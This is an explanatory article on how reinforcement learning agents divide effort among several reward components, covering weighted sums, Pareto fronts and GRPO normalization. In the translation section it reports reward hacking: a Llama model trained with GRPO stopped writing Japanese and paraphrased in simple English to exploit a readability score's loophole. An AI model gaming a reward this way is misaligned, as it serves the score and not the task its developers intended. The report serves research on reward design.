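# How Reinforcement Learning Agents Divide Effort Among Separate Reward Components

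## What does it mean for an agent to divide effort among reward components?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many agents now learn from several scores at once. For instance, a developer training a language model on mathematics problems may score each answer for correctness, brevity and keeping to a required layout, then add up the scores. But the model has a limited number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in which to answer, and the tokens it uses to check a calculation also make the answer longer. Training therefore determines how the model divides its tokens among conflicting aims, and the result is often not what the developer intended.

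### Policy, rollout, return and advantage

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. For the language model in the example, the policy is the model itself, which takes the question and the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the question to the last token of the answer. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to key concepts in reinforcement learning, treats "rollout" as a synonym of "trajectory" and "episode".

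The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a rollout. In games and robotics, rewards arrive step by step, and designers often discount later ones so that they count for less. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners drop this discount for language models because they optimize the whole answer rather than each token. So in the example, each answer gets a single reward, which is also the return.

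A return on its own is hard to learn from, since a score of 2 may be good on a hard question and poor on an easy one. The advantage measures how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. Suppose the model answers one question four times and earns 3, 2, 2 and 1. With the average, 2, as the baseline, the advantages are 1, 0, 0 and −1. Lambert gives the core of the training step, which with the advantage A as the score reads

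Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the gradient term is the direction to change them that makes action a more likely in situation s. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage scales the step. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, computes its baseline from several answers to the same question, much as in the example.

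### Components, weights and effort

A reward component is one of several separately specified scores that together make up the reward. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives exact formulas for the three in the running example, each with values between 0 and 1. Correctness is 1 if the answer in the response matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Format is 1 if the response fits a fixed pattern of tags, and 0 otherwise. Length is graded:

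length reward = 1 − x²,

where x is how far the response has gone from a lower limit (x = 0) to an upper limit (x = 1). A response halfway between the limits earns 0.75. Because of the square, saving a token pays most near the upper limit and almost nothing near the lower one. Other designs are cruder. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, used a length reward of 1 for any response of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 for anything longer, so that a model gains nothing by going from 3,900 tokens to 500.

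What a designer would ideally like is a policy that maximizes every component. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, write this down as a system of separate maximization problems, one per component, and note that in general no single policy solves them all. The dominant workaround is the weighted sum. The designer multiplies each component Rₖ by a number, its weight wₖ, and adds the results:

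R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ.

The agent then has one number to maximize. However, a short wrong answer and a long right one can earn the same total, and an update computed from the total alone cannot distinguish between them. Shelton (2000) warned in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* that collapsing several rewards into one can discard vital information and lead to incorrect solutions.

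Effort here means any finite resource that the agent can spend on one component or another, such as time steps for a robot, tool calls for a software agent or tokens for a language model. In the running example, tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a correct answer, tokens in tags secure the format score, and tokens left unspent earn the length score. The word describes only behaviour. An observer can count the tokens that go into each part of an answer but can't infer from the count whether the model feels strain, cares about the result or intends anything. Sometimes the same tokens serve two components, since a pass over the layout can also catch an arithmetic slip.

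When effort is measured in a unit such as tokens, the weights on the reward components determine how much effort a given gain is worth. *OrderGrad* (2026) describes a GRPO baseline whose reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.2 times the response's length as a fraction of 3,072 tokens. Using 1,000 extra tokens reduces the reward by about 0.065, so doing so is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of a correct answer by more than about 6.5 percentage points. *CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this trade-off by defining utility as the probability of a correct answer minus λ times a penalty for using n tokens. The best policy keeps generating tokens until the gain in accuracy from a few more is smaller than the weighted penalty they add. That point comes sooner on easy questions, where accuracy levels off early.

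### The designer's best division, the formula's best and the trained one

A model could divide its tokens among the reward components in many ways. One division best serves everything the designer cares about, one earns the highest weighted sum under the formula the designer wrote, and one is what the model actually does after training. Any two of these may differ.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) draws a similar distinction for machine learning in general. The ideal specification is what the designer actually wants, the design specification is the objective the designer writes into the system, and the revealed specification is the system's observed behaviour. In the paper's example, the designer wants a robot to move a mug quickly without breaking anything, while the robot's formula rewards distance from other objects and penalizes delay and wrong placement.

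Misallocation is a division of effort that yields less of what the designer values than another feasible division would. It can come from either of two gaps. If the formula's best division differs from the designer's best, the formula is at fault, and better training will only make the agent follow it more faithfully. If the trained agent falls short of the formula's best, the fault lies in training, and new weights may not help. (There is also the question of what happens to qualities that no component measures, which belongs to the gap between designer and formula.)

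Results from Liu and colleagues show why it is useful to keep the two apart. They trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, with equal weights on correctness and on staying within 4,000 tokens, and tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Before training, the model solved 29.8% of the problems and exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its answers. After training with GRPO, it solved 23.1% and exceeded the limit in 10.8%. The sum of the two average scores rose from about 0.38 to about 1.12, a large improvement by the formula. A designer who cares mostly about correct answers would consider the result worse, and could blame the weights if these were the only figures. But Liu and colleagues also trained the model with the same rewards and weights and a different way of computing advantages. That version solved 29.4% and exceeded the limit in 6.5%, which is better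 on both counts. So for any positive weights, the first trained model missed a better division that was achievable. The pattern held on AIME for the two larger models in the study; on other problem sets, the accuracy differences were mostly small and sometimes went the other way.

### The rule of equal marginal returns

What would the best division look like? The problem is older than the field. Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, posed it for operations research: someone has a limited amount of effort for two related tasks and wants the best overall result. Write eₖ for the effort that goes to component k, fₖ(eₖ) for the score which that effort produces, and B for the whole budget. The task is to maximize

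w₁f₁(e₁) + … + wₙfₙ(eₙ), subject to e₁ + … + eₙ = B.

The marginal return of component k is the extra value from one more small unit of effort on it, wₖfₖ′(eₖ). Now suppose that the marginal return on correctness is 0.2 and on format 0.1. Moving one small unit from format to correctness loses 0.1 and gains 0.2, so the division was not the best one. The same argument works against any division in which two components in use have different marginal returns. At the best division, therefore, all of them are equal:

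wₖfₖ′(eₖ) = λ for every component in use.

A component may also receive no effort, if even the first unit of effort put into it would return no more than λ. Economists have used this condition since the nineteenth century to describe how a buyer divides money among goods.

The formal method uses Lagrange multipliers. One subtracts λ(e₁ + … + eₙ − B) from the objective and sets the derivative with respect to each eᵢ to zero, so the marginal return on every component equals λ. The multiplier λ is the shadow price, the value of one more unit of the shared resource. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equality for a fixed supply of tokens that a language model must spread over many questions, and defines the shadow price as the gain in total value from one extra token.

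The rule of equal marginal returns requires that returns diminish, so that each further unit of effort on a component adds less than the last. Wan and colleagues found that reasoning tokens do not always behave this way. When they sorted a mathematics model's answers by length, short attempts at hard problems failed consistently, accuracy rose steeply past some threshold, and then extra length added little or even lowered accuracy. On such S-shaped curves, equal marginal returns can mark a very bad division. Suppose two tasks each yield nothing until they have received 60 units, and the budget is 100. A 50/50 split makes the marginal returns equal, since both are zero, but produces nothing. Wan and colleagues therefore give a question tokens only if its total value exceeds the number of tokens it would receive multiplied by the shadow price.

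### A worked example with square roots

Square roots give a simple case of diminishing returns. Let the model have 100 units of effort, e₁ for correctness and e₂ for format (leaving length aside), and let the designer value the outcome at

V = w₁√e₁ + w₂√e₂.

The marginal return on each component is wₖ/(2√eₖ). At the best division, both marginal returns equal the same value λ, so eₖ = wₖ²/(4λ²), and effort is proportional to the square of the weight. With weights 3 and 1, the best division is 90/10, whereas dividing effort in proportion to the weights would give 75/25.

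| Effort on correctness / format | Marginal return, correctness | Marginal return, format | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.150 | unbounded | 30.0 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 31.6 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.168 | 0.112 | 31.3 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.173 | 0.100 | 31.0 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.212 | 0.071 | 28.3 |

The shadow price at the best division is 0.158, so increasing the budget to 101 units would raise the best attainable value by about 0.16. Moving ten units from correctness to format, starting from the best division, lowers the value by only 0.3, while moving forty lowers it by 3.3. Moving ten units from format to correctness lowers it by 1.6, because format then gets nothing, and its first units add the most.

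This example can show both sources of misallocation. Suppose the designer's real weights are 3 and 1, but the formula uses 2 and 1. The formula's best division is then 80/20, and the designer loses 0.3 because of the wrong weight. If training stops at 50/50, the designer loses another 3.0. The two errors can also offset each other. If training had overshot to 90/10, the agent would have fallen slightly short of the formula's maximum but, by luck, given the designer the best possible result.

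Effort divides in proportion to the squared weights here because each component's reward grows with the square root of effort. Other curves give different divisions for the same weights, so nobody can work out the intended division from the weights without knowing how each component responds to effort.

### Fixed budgets for resources, influence and reward

A designer can fix part of the division instead of leaving it all to the agent. A fixed sub-budget is an amount reserved in advance for one component, even if another could make better use of it. The limited quantity may be a resource, influence over the policy, or the reward itself, and these three arrangements work quite differently.

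A resource budget limits how much the agent may use for each component. It works like a household that keeps its cash in separate envelopes and leaves the food money alone even when the boiler breaks. A language model might be allowed at most 500 tokens for checking the layout. Wan and colleagues describe a similar standard practice of setting the same token limit for every question, easy or hard. In the square-root example, a limit of 50 units for each component holds the value at 28.3, while limits of 90 and 10 still allow the best possible value.

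An influence budget limits how strongly a component can steer changes in the policy during training. It works like a committee in which every department has one vote, so a department with little at stake has as much say as one with a lot at stake. Designers get a similar effect when they rescale each component by its own mean and spread before adding the components up (per-component normalization). This does not set how many tokens the agent uses on each component. A component with a quarter of the influence may still take most of the effort if raising its score takes many tokens.

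A reward budget limits how much reward a component can contribute. If homework counts for at most 20 points out of 100 in a course, a student who works on it every weekend still can't get more than 20 points for it. The length reward that Liu and colleagues used is capped at 1, which it reaches at 4,000 tokens. An agent can still put more effort into a capped component, but past a certain point the extra effort earns no more reward. If format in the square-root example can contribute at most 2, it reaches that cap after 4 units of effort. The best division under the formula then moves from 90/10 to 96/4, and the total value to a designer who still values format without a cap falls from 31.6 to 31.4.

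## When does maximizing a weighted sum lead an agent to neglect a component?

An agent can earn the highest available reward while giving a component no effort. In the square-root example, format received 10 of the 100 units. If the scores depended on effort in a different way, the best division could be 100/0 with the same weights of 3 and 1, even with no error in training.

### Constant and increasing returns

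Suppose that each unit of effort adds one point to a component, however much effort went in before. The value is then V = 3e₁ + e₂. The marginal returns are 3 and 1 however the agent divides its effort, so it should put all of it into correctness. It should do the same with weights of 1.01 and 1, but swapping those two weights would move all the effort to the other component. A designer who adjusts the weights to find a balance will therefore see the agent jump from one component to the other.

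Increasing returns strengthen the incentive to concentrate on one component. Suppose two components have equal weights and each scores e²/100, where e is the effort spent on it out of a total of 100. A 50/50 split earns 25 + 25 = 50, the lowest total of any split, while 100/0 earns 100. The curves that Wan and colleagues found for hard mathematics problems show increasing returns in their steep part.

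Diminishing returns usually lead an agent to spread its effort, but not always. Suppose correctness still contributes 3√e₁, while format contributes a constant 0.1 per unit. If the agent puts all 100 units into correctness, the last one still adds about 0.15, more than it would add in format, so format gets nothing. The marginal return on correctness falls to 0.1 at 225 units, so an agent with a larger budget would put the excess into format. With 300 units, it would put 75 there.

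Neglecting a component is not a mistake if the weighted sum accurately describes what the designer values. But designers often want some of each component, and a weighted sum has no term that rewards balance.

### The Pareto front and its dents

Plotting policies helps show which ones a weighted sum can select. Each policy is a point, with its average return on one component on the horizontal axis and its average return on the other on the vertical axis. A policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this front from the convex hull, which contains only the policies that maximize a weighted sum for some choice of weights. No weights will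 select a policy that is on the front but not in the hull, even though no other policy does better on one component without doing worse on the other.

With two components, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, w₁x + w₂y = c, whose slope depends on the weights. Raising c slides the line outwards, and the best policy is the last point it touches. If the Pareto front bulges outwards, every point on it is the last one touched for some slope. If the front has a dent (a non-convex part), the line last touches the front at points on either side of the dent, so no choice of weights selects a point inside it. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) applies this argument to language models trained with fixed weights, using a hyperplane instead of a line for more than two components. When components compete for a fixed budget,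 diminishing returns produce a bulge, constant returns a straight edge and increasing returns a dent.

Suppose an agent can choose among three policies with returns (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), none of which dominates another. If the first component has weight w and the second 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5 and the agent never chooses (4, 4). At w = 0.5 the two extremes tie, and any change in the weights breaks the tie. A compromise can win only if it lies above the straight line between the extremes, which passes through (5, 5). A policy with returns (6, 6) would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

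*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mine owner choosing among three sites. Two sites each yield one mineral, and the third yields smaller amounts of both. The owner prefers the third because it partly satisfies clients with different needs, but no prices for the minerals would give it the highest total value.

Maximizing a weighted sum can also rule out an unequal compromise. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) describes a maze where a guinea pig can reach one of four stashes of hay and carrot, worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). No other stash beats the fourth on both foods. But a guinea pig that maximizes a weighted sum will never choose it, because the first stash is better when hay's weight is above 0.6 and the third is better when it is lower.

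*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared methods in small discrete environments and found that, as expected from the geometry, weighted-sum methods had difficulty finding solutions in the dents, even with 11 different settings of the weights. Pareto Q-learning, which stores a set of undominated outcomes for each action instead of a single score, found most of the front. In one environment, it also settled after 60,000 time steps, compared with 150,000 for the weighted-sum learner.

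### Balance on average or in every episode

An agent that alternates between the two extreme policies averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both components. Roijers and colleagues show that, for any policy in a dent, some mixture of policies on the hull has average returns at least as high on every component. But maximizing a weighted sum gives the agent no reason to alternate. At equal weights, alternating yields the same weighted sum as either extreme policy, and at any other weights it yields less than one of them.

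An agent that alternates between components also serves only one of them in any episode. A language model that alternated between correctness and layout would give half its users correct but unreadable answers and the other half neat but wrong ones. Its average scores on the two components would look balanced, even though no user got an answer that was both correct and readable.

Whether this matters depends on where the designer applies the utility function, the rule that turns several returns into one measure of value. Let G be the list of component returns from one episode and u the utility function. The designer can maximize

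u(E[G]), the utility of the average returns, or

E[u(G)], the average of each episode's utility.

The literature names these criteria scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. For a weighted sum they are identical, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For the minimum of the two components they select different policies:

| Policy | Average returns | Weighted sum, weights ½ and ½ | Minimum of the averages | Average of each episode's minimum |
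|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate between extremes | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the minimum of the averages alternates, while one that maximizes the average of the minimums chooses (4, 4). Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so the averages matter. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to succeed by itself. Similarly, a patient who will undergo a treatment only once needs that one treatment to succeed.

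Where an episode begins and ends also matters. Roijers and colleagues consider an agent that chooses repeatedly among actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two yields (3, 3) after two steps, while choosing the third twice yields (2, 2). Because both steps of the alternation fall within one episode, alternating is better under either criterion if the episode lasts an even number of steps and later rewards are not discounted.

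*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) compares three timescales for applying a utility function in a simulated workplace. A scheduler assigns three workers to three toxic tasks for 30 days. Each worker's dose is a separate component, and the S-shaped utility function penalizes doses above about 25 units a day or 400 a month. With the utility applied to daily doses, the scheduler tended to leave workers on the tasks that matched their skills. The most skilled worker would then receive about 17.5 units a day, which is under the daily limit but adds up to 525 over the month. With the utility applied to monthly totals, the scheduler rotated the workers and kept each one's monthly dose near 400. With the utility applied to long-run averages, it protected two workers at the expense of the least experienced one.

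An agent with a non-linear utility function can still neglect a component. An S-shaped penalty, for example, flattens once a dose is far above the threshold, so further exposure for the same worker adds almost no penalty. Mertens and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for each timescale, so some of the contrast may come from the algorithms. They also used only three random seeds.

### Alternatives to the weighted sum and their costs

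Taking the minimum makes the reward equal to the lowest component score. It therefore values (4, 4) and (4, 100) equally, which is its most obvious drawback. If the weakest component cannot improve, for example because a question is too hard for the model, the agent gains nothing by improving the others. The components also need comparable scales, since a score out of 100 will rarely be the minimum when another score is out of 1.

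Maximizing the minimum is also harder when rewards arrive step by step, because the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent chooses between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has earned (3, 3) so far, it should take (4, 4), which makes its smaller total 7 instead of 3. If it has earned (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), which makes its smaller total 5 instead of 4. Many standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a policy into the next reward plus the value of everything after it. That split fails here unless the agent's state includes its running totals.

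Chebyshev scalarization measures the distance to a target. The designer chooses an ambitious target pₖ for each component, and the agent minimizes the largest weighted shortfall:

maxₖ wₖ|pₖ − Vₖ|,

where Vₖ is the policy's average return on component k. With a target of (10, 10) and equal weights of 1, each extreme policy has a largest shortfall of 10 and (4, 4) has one of only 6. Roijers and colleagues include a small additional penalty for the sum of the shortfalls, so that progress on any component always counts for something. With that addition, every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some weights.

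The designer has to choose the target, however, and shortfalls do not add up over time. Suppose the target is (3, 3) and an agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0). Its total hits the target exactly, but scoring the two steps separately would record a shortfall of 3 each time. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* found that Chebyshev scalarization reached several solutions that weighted sums missed, but not the whole front. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smoothed version handles dents in the front better than weighted sums do, but still has trouble when the front also has gaps.

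Lexicographic order ranks the components by priority. The agent maximizes the first and uses the second only to break ties. This suits a first component that the designer would never trade away, but it can lead the agent to severely neglect the second. For example, the agent prefers returns of (10, 0) to (9.99, 10). Exact ties are rare when returns are averages of noisy scores, so the second component may rarely affect the agent's choice. Designers can soften the rule by requiring only that the first component reach a threshold, which leads to constrained training, or they can avoid a combined score, as in Shelton's voting method.

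Agents can also be hard to train with non-linear rules. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several attempts to build such rules into PPO, a common algorithm for updating policies, and explains why each failed. One attempt increased each component's advantage according to its gap from a reference policy on the front, but the result was no longer a valid advantage as PPO requires.

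### Can one scalar reward express every trade-off?

Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single number, the reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that maximizing reward is sufficient to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They argued that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that a solution to the general problem of maximizing such a reward would cover multi-objective learning as a special case.

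Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reversed that last argument by treating a single reward as the special case with one component. They pointed out that weighted sums miss policies in the concave parts of the Pareto front and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. They also argued that an agent that sees only the total has no basis for adapting when priorities change, while one that sees the components can learn policies for other priorities in advance.

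*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a theorem about scalar rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If one such reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining the components' expected returns, then a weighted sum of the components also produces that order. Therefore, no such reward is equivalent to ranking policies by their lowest expected component return or by lexicographic order, except in degenerate cases such as when one component is always the lowest.

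But Skalse and Abate also show that for any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some scalar reward makes that policy optimal. A designer who wants (4, 4) could write a new reward for exactly those actions. This supports the scalar view only if identifying the best policy is enough. Skalse and Abate think it isn't, because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does find. The designer would also need to know the desired behaviour beforehand.

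*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the exact conditions that preferences must meet for a scalar reward to represent them. One condition, independence, requires that if A is better than B, a coin flip between A and C is better than a coin flip between B and C. Ranking options by their lowest component average violates this condition. Under this rule, (4, 4) ranks above (10, 0), but after each is mixed equally with (0, 10), the averages are (2, 7) and (5, 5), and the order reverses. One can conclude that such a preference is incoherent or that independence is too strict. The second conclusion is attractive when the components are the interests of different people, and Hayes and colleagues count fairness among the goals for which a single reward may be difficult or impossible to design.

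The average of each episode's minimum does satisfy independence, because it is an ordinary expected value. A scalar reward can express it if the designer gives the minimum as a single reward at the end of the episode. Language models usually receive one reward per answer, so a designer can score each answer by its weakest component within standard reinforcement learning. For these models, the usual practice of summing components is much more restrictive than the scalar format.

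Later defences of scalar reward do not depend on fixed weights either. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) suggests using a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with its user and environment and outputs one reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's feedback would correct the combination over time. *LEMUR* (2026) restates the objection that a single reward learned from human comparisons can mix up distinct criteria.

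Even when a suitable scalar reward exists, designers may not find it. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual procedure as semi-blind, because engineers guess a formula, train the agent, inspect its behaviour and adjust the formula until the result is acceptable. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single hand-designed reward and got acceptable results. The second compared policies from several utility functions and found some that were better.

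## Why does training favour the component whose scores vary most?

Training may not produce a balanced policy even when one would earn the highest weighted sum. GRPO learns only from differences in score among rollouts of the same prompt. If the rollouts' scores differ widely on one component and hardly at all on another, the update depends almost entirely on the first, even if both have the same weight.

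### How GRPO turns several scores into one advantage

GRPO processes each prompt in four steps. It samples a group of G rollouts from the current policy (between 2 and 16 in the experiments below). For each rollout j, it adds the weighted component scores to get a total Sⱼ. It then subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals spread:

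Aⱼ = (Sⱼ − mean(S₁, …, S_G)) / std(S₁, …, S_G).

Every token in rollout j receives the advantage Aⱼ, whichever component that token helped or hurt. Suppose a model answers one question four times, with equal weights on correctness and length:

| Answer | Correctness | Length score | Total | Total minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
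| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.41 |

The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.354. Training makes answer 1 more likely and answer 4 less likely, and learns nothing from the other two. (Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead of G inside the standard deviation, which makes the advantages slightly smaller. The calculations here use G unless stated otherwise.)

Subtracting the mean removes each component's average level and leaves only its variation. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's influence therefore depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation. Each component's score equals its group mean plus σₖzₖ, where σₖ is its standard deviation and zₖ is the number of standard deviations the rollout lies above the mean. After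 subtraction, component k contributes wₖσₖzₖ, where wₖ is its weight.

The spread of a component's scores depends partly on units, since a score out of 10 varies more than the same score out of 1. It also depends on how often the current policy succeeds. A pass-or-fail component that rollouts pass with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half of them pass and about 0.1 when 99% or 1% do. With the same weight, a component with a 99% or 1% pass rate therefore has about a fifth of the influence of one with a 50% pass rate.

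### The correlation between a component and the advantage

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove how closely each component's score tracks the advantage that GRPO computes from the total:

corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ).

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of component i (after any weighting), σ is that of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the covariances between component i and all the others. The formula holds because the advantage is the total shifted and rescaled, which doesn't change correlations, so a component correlates with the advantage exactly as it does with the total. The formula assumes a very large group. In a group of 8, the correlation fluctuates from one prompt to the next.

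If the components are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ. For two components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the variances add up to 26, so σ is about 5.1 and the correlations are 1/5.1 ≈ 0.20 and 5/5.1 ≈ 0.98. The second component accounts for 96% of the variance of the advantage.

To remedy this, Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO, which normalizes each component using its own mean and standard deviation within the group. If the K components are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two components. Changing a component's units has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change.

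Components that compete can fare worse under GRPO than the uncorrelated case suggests. Suppose the same two components have a correlation of −0.3:

| Method | Correlation between components | Small-spread component and advantage | Large-spread component and advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| GRPO | −0.3 | −0.10 | 0.98 |
| Per-component normalization | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Per-component normalization | −0.3 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

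Under GRPO, the component with the smaller spread is now negatively correlated with the advantage, so training tends to make rollouts that do well on it less likely. With these spreads, this happens whenever the correlation between the components is below −0.2.

GRPO favours the component whose scores vary most because its formula counts points. If one component varies over a range five times as wide as another's, a good rollout can gain five times as many points on it. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) specify the difference between adding the raw scores first and normalizing them first. Adding first follows the weighted sum that the designer wrote, whereas normalizing first follows a different sum, in which each weight is divided by the component's standard deviation on that prompt. GRPO's behaviour is therefore a fault that normalization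 corrects only if the designer meant the weights to express importance, and not a rate of exchange between points on different scales.

### Bandits, and a translator that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues first tested the theorem on a bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly picks one of 50 options. Each option has a hidden value, and three components return that value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10, 1 or 0.1. The middle component also has a tenth of the noisiest one subtracted from it. Over five runs, GRPO learned the two quieter components slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. The same option is best on every component, so the agent never had to sacrifice one for another. GRPO did badly because the noise in one component obscured clearer information in the others.

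Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese with two reward components that involve a trade-off. BLEURT measures how closely the meaning matches a reference translation, and jReadability measures how easy the Japanese is to read. Within each type of text in the test set, the standard deviation was about 0.13 to 0.23 for readability scores and 0.05 to 0.09 for BLEURT scores. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often each trained model's translation was better than the untrained model's.

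| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred to untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

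GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. The Llama model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. When asked to translate a sentence about technology and working from home, it paraphrased the beginning in simple English and received a readability score of 0.99. The MO-GRPO version wrote in Japanese but mistranslated "from home" as "from homework".

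Larger groups made GRPO's imbalance worse. When Ichihara and colleagues raised the group size for Sarashina from 2 to 6, readability under GRPO rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and BLEURT fell from 0.67 to 0.64. A shortage of samples therefore did not cause the imbalance. The imbalance was weaker in larger models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained readability under GRPO without losing accuracy, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost only 0.02 on BLEURT.

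An experiment on translation into Chinese separates the effect of the readability score's wide spread from the effect of its flaw. After GRPO training with a multilingual readability score, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language. The share of such outputs under GRPO fell to 1.2%, and the judge preferred GRPO's translations to those of the untrained model 71.5% of the time, close to the 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Most of the harm therefore came from the score's loophole for text in the wrong language, and the score's wide spread increased the incentive to exploit it.

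Giving components equal influence can also leave their scores almost unchanged. In a test on general instructions, one component was a quality score that tends to favour long answers, and the other rewarded answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81, while its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to where they started. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two components conflict and both matter. The same scores would also result if the components had cancelled each other out and the model had learned almost nothing.

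### Different achievements, the same advantage

Liu and colleagues, whose AIME results opened the comparison between a formula's best division and the trained one, found a fault in GRPO that can occur even when all components have the same scale. Suppose there are two rollouts and two pass-or-fail components. The better rollout may pass one check more than the other rollout, or two. The table shows the advantages under their convention, which divides by G − 1:

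| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO | GRPO without the standard deviation | Per-component normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | ∓0.71 | ∓0.5 | ∓0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | ∓0.71 | ∓1 | ∓1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | ∓0.71 | ∓0.5 | ∓0.71 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one of the two rollouts in a group fails both checks, GRPO treats the other the same whether it passes one check or both, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between their rewards. With only two rollouts, this affects how strongly training responds but not which rollout it favours.

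In larger groups, per-component normalization also changes how rollouts compare with one another. Suppose a group has four answers, of which one is correct but messy, two are neat but wrong, and one is both wrong and messy. With equal weights, the first three have the same total, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.58. Per-component normalization gives the correct answer 0.73 and each neat one 0.42, because correctness is rarer than neatness in this group.

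Per-component normalization does not always preserve more detail than GRPO. Liu and colleagues describe three rollouts that each pass exactly one check, two passing the first and one the second. With equal weights, per-component normalization gives all three an advantage of zero, as GRPO does, because each rollout's normalized scores on the two checks are opposites and add up to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude instead that only GRPO would give all three zero.

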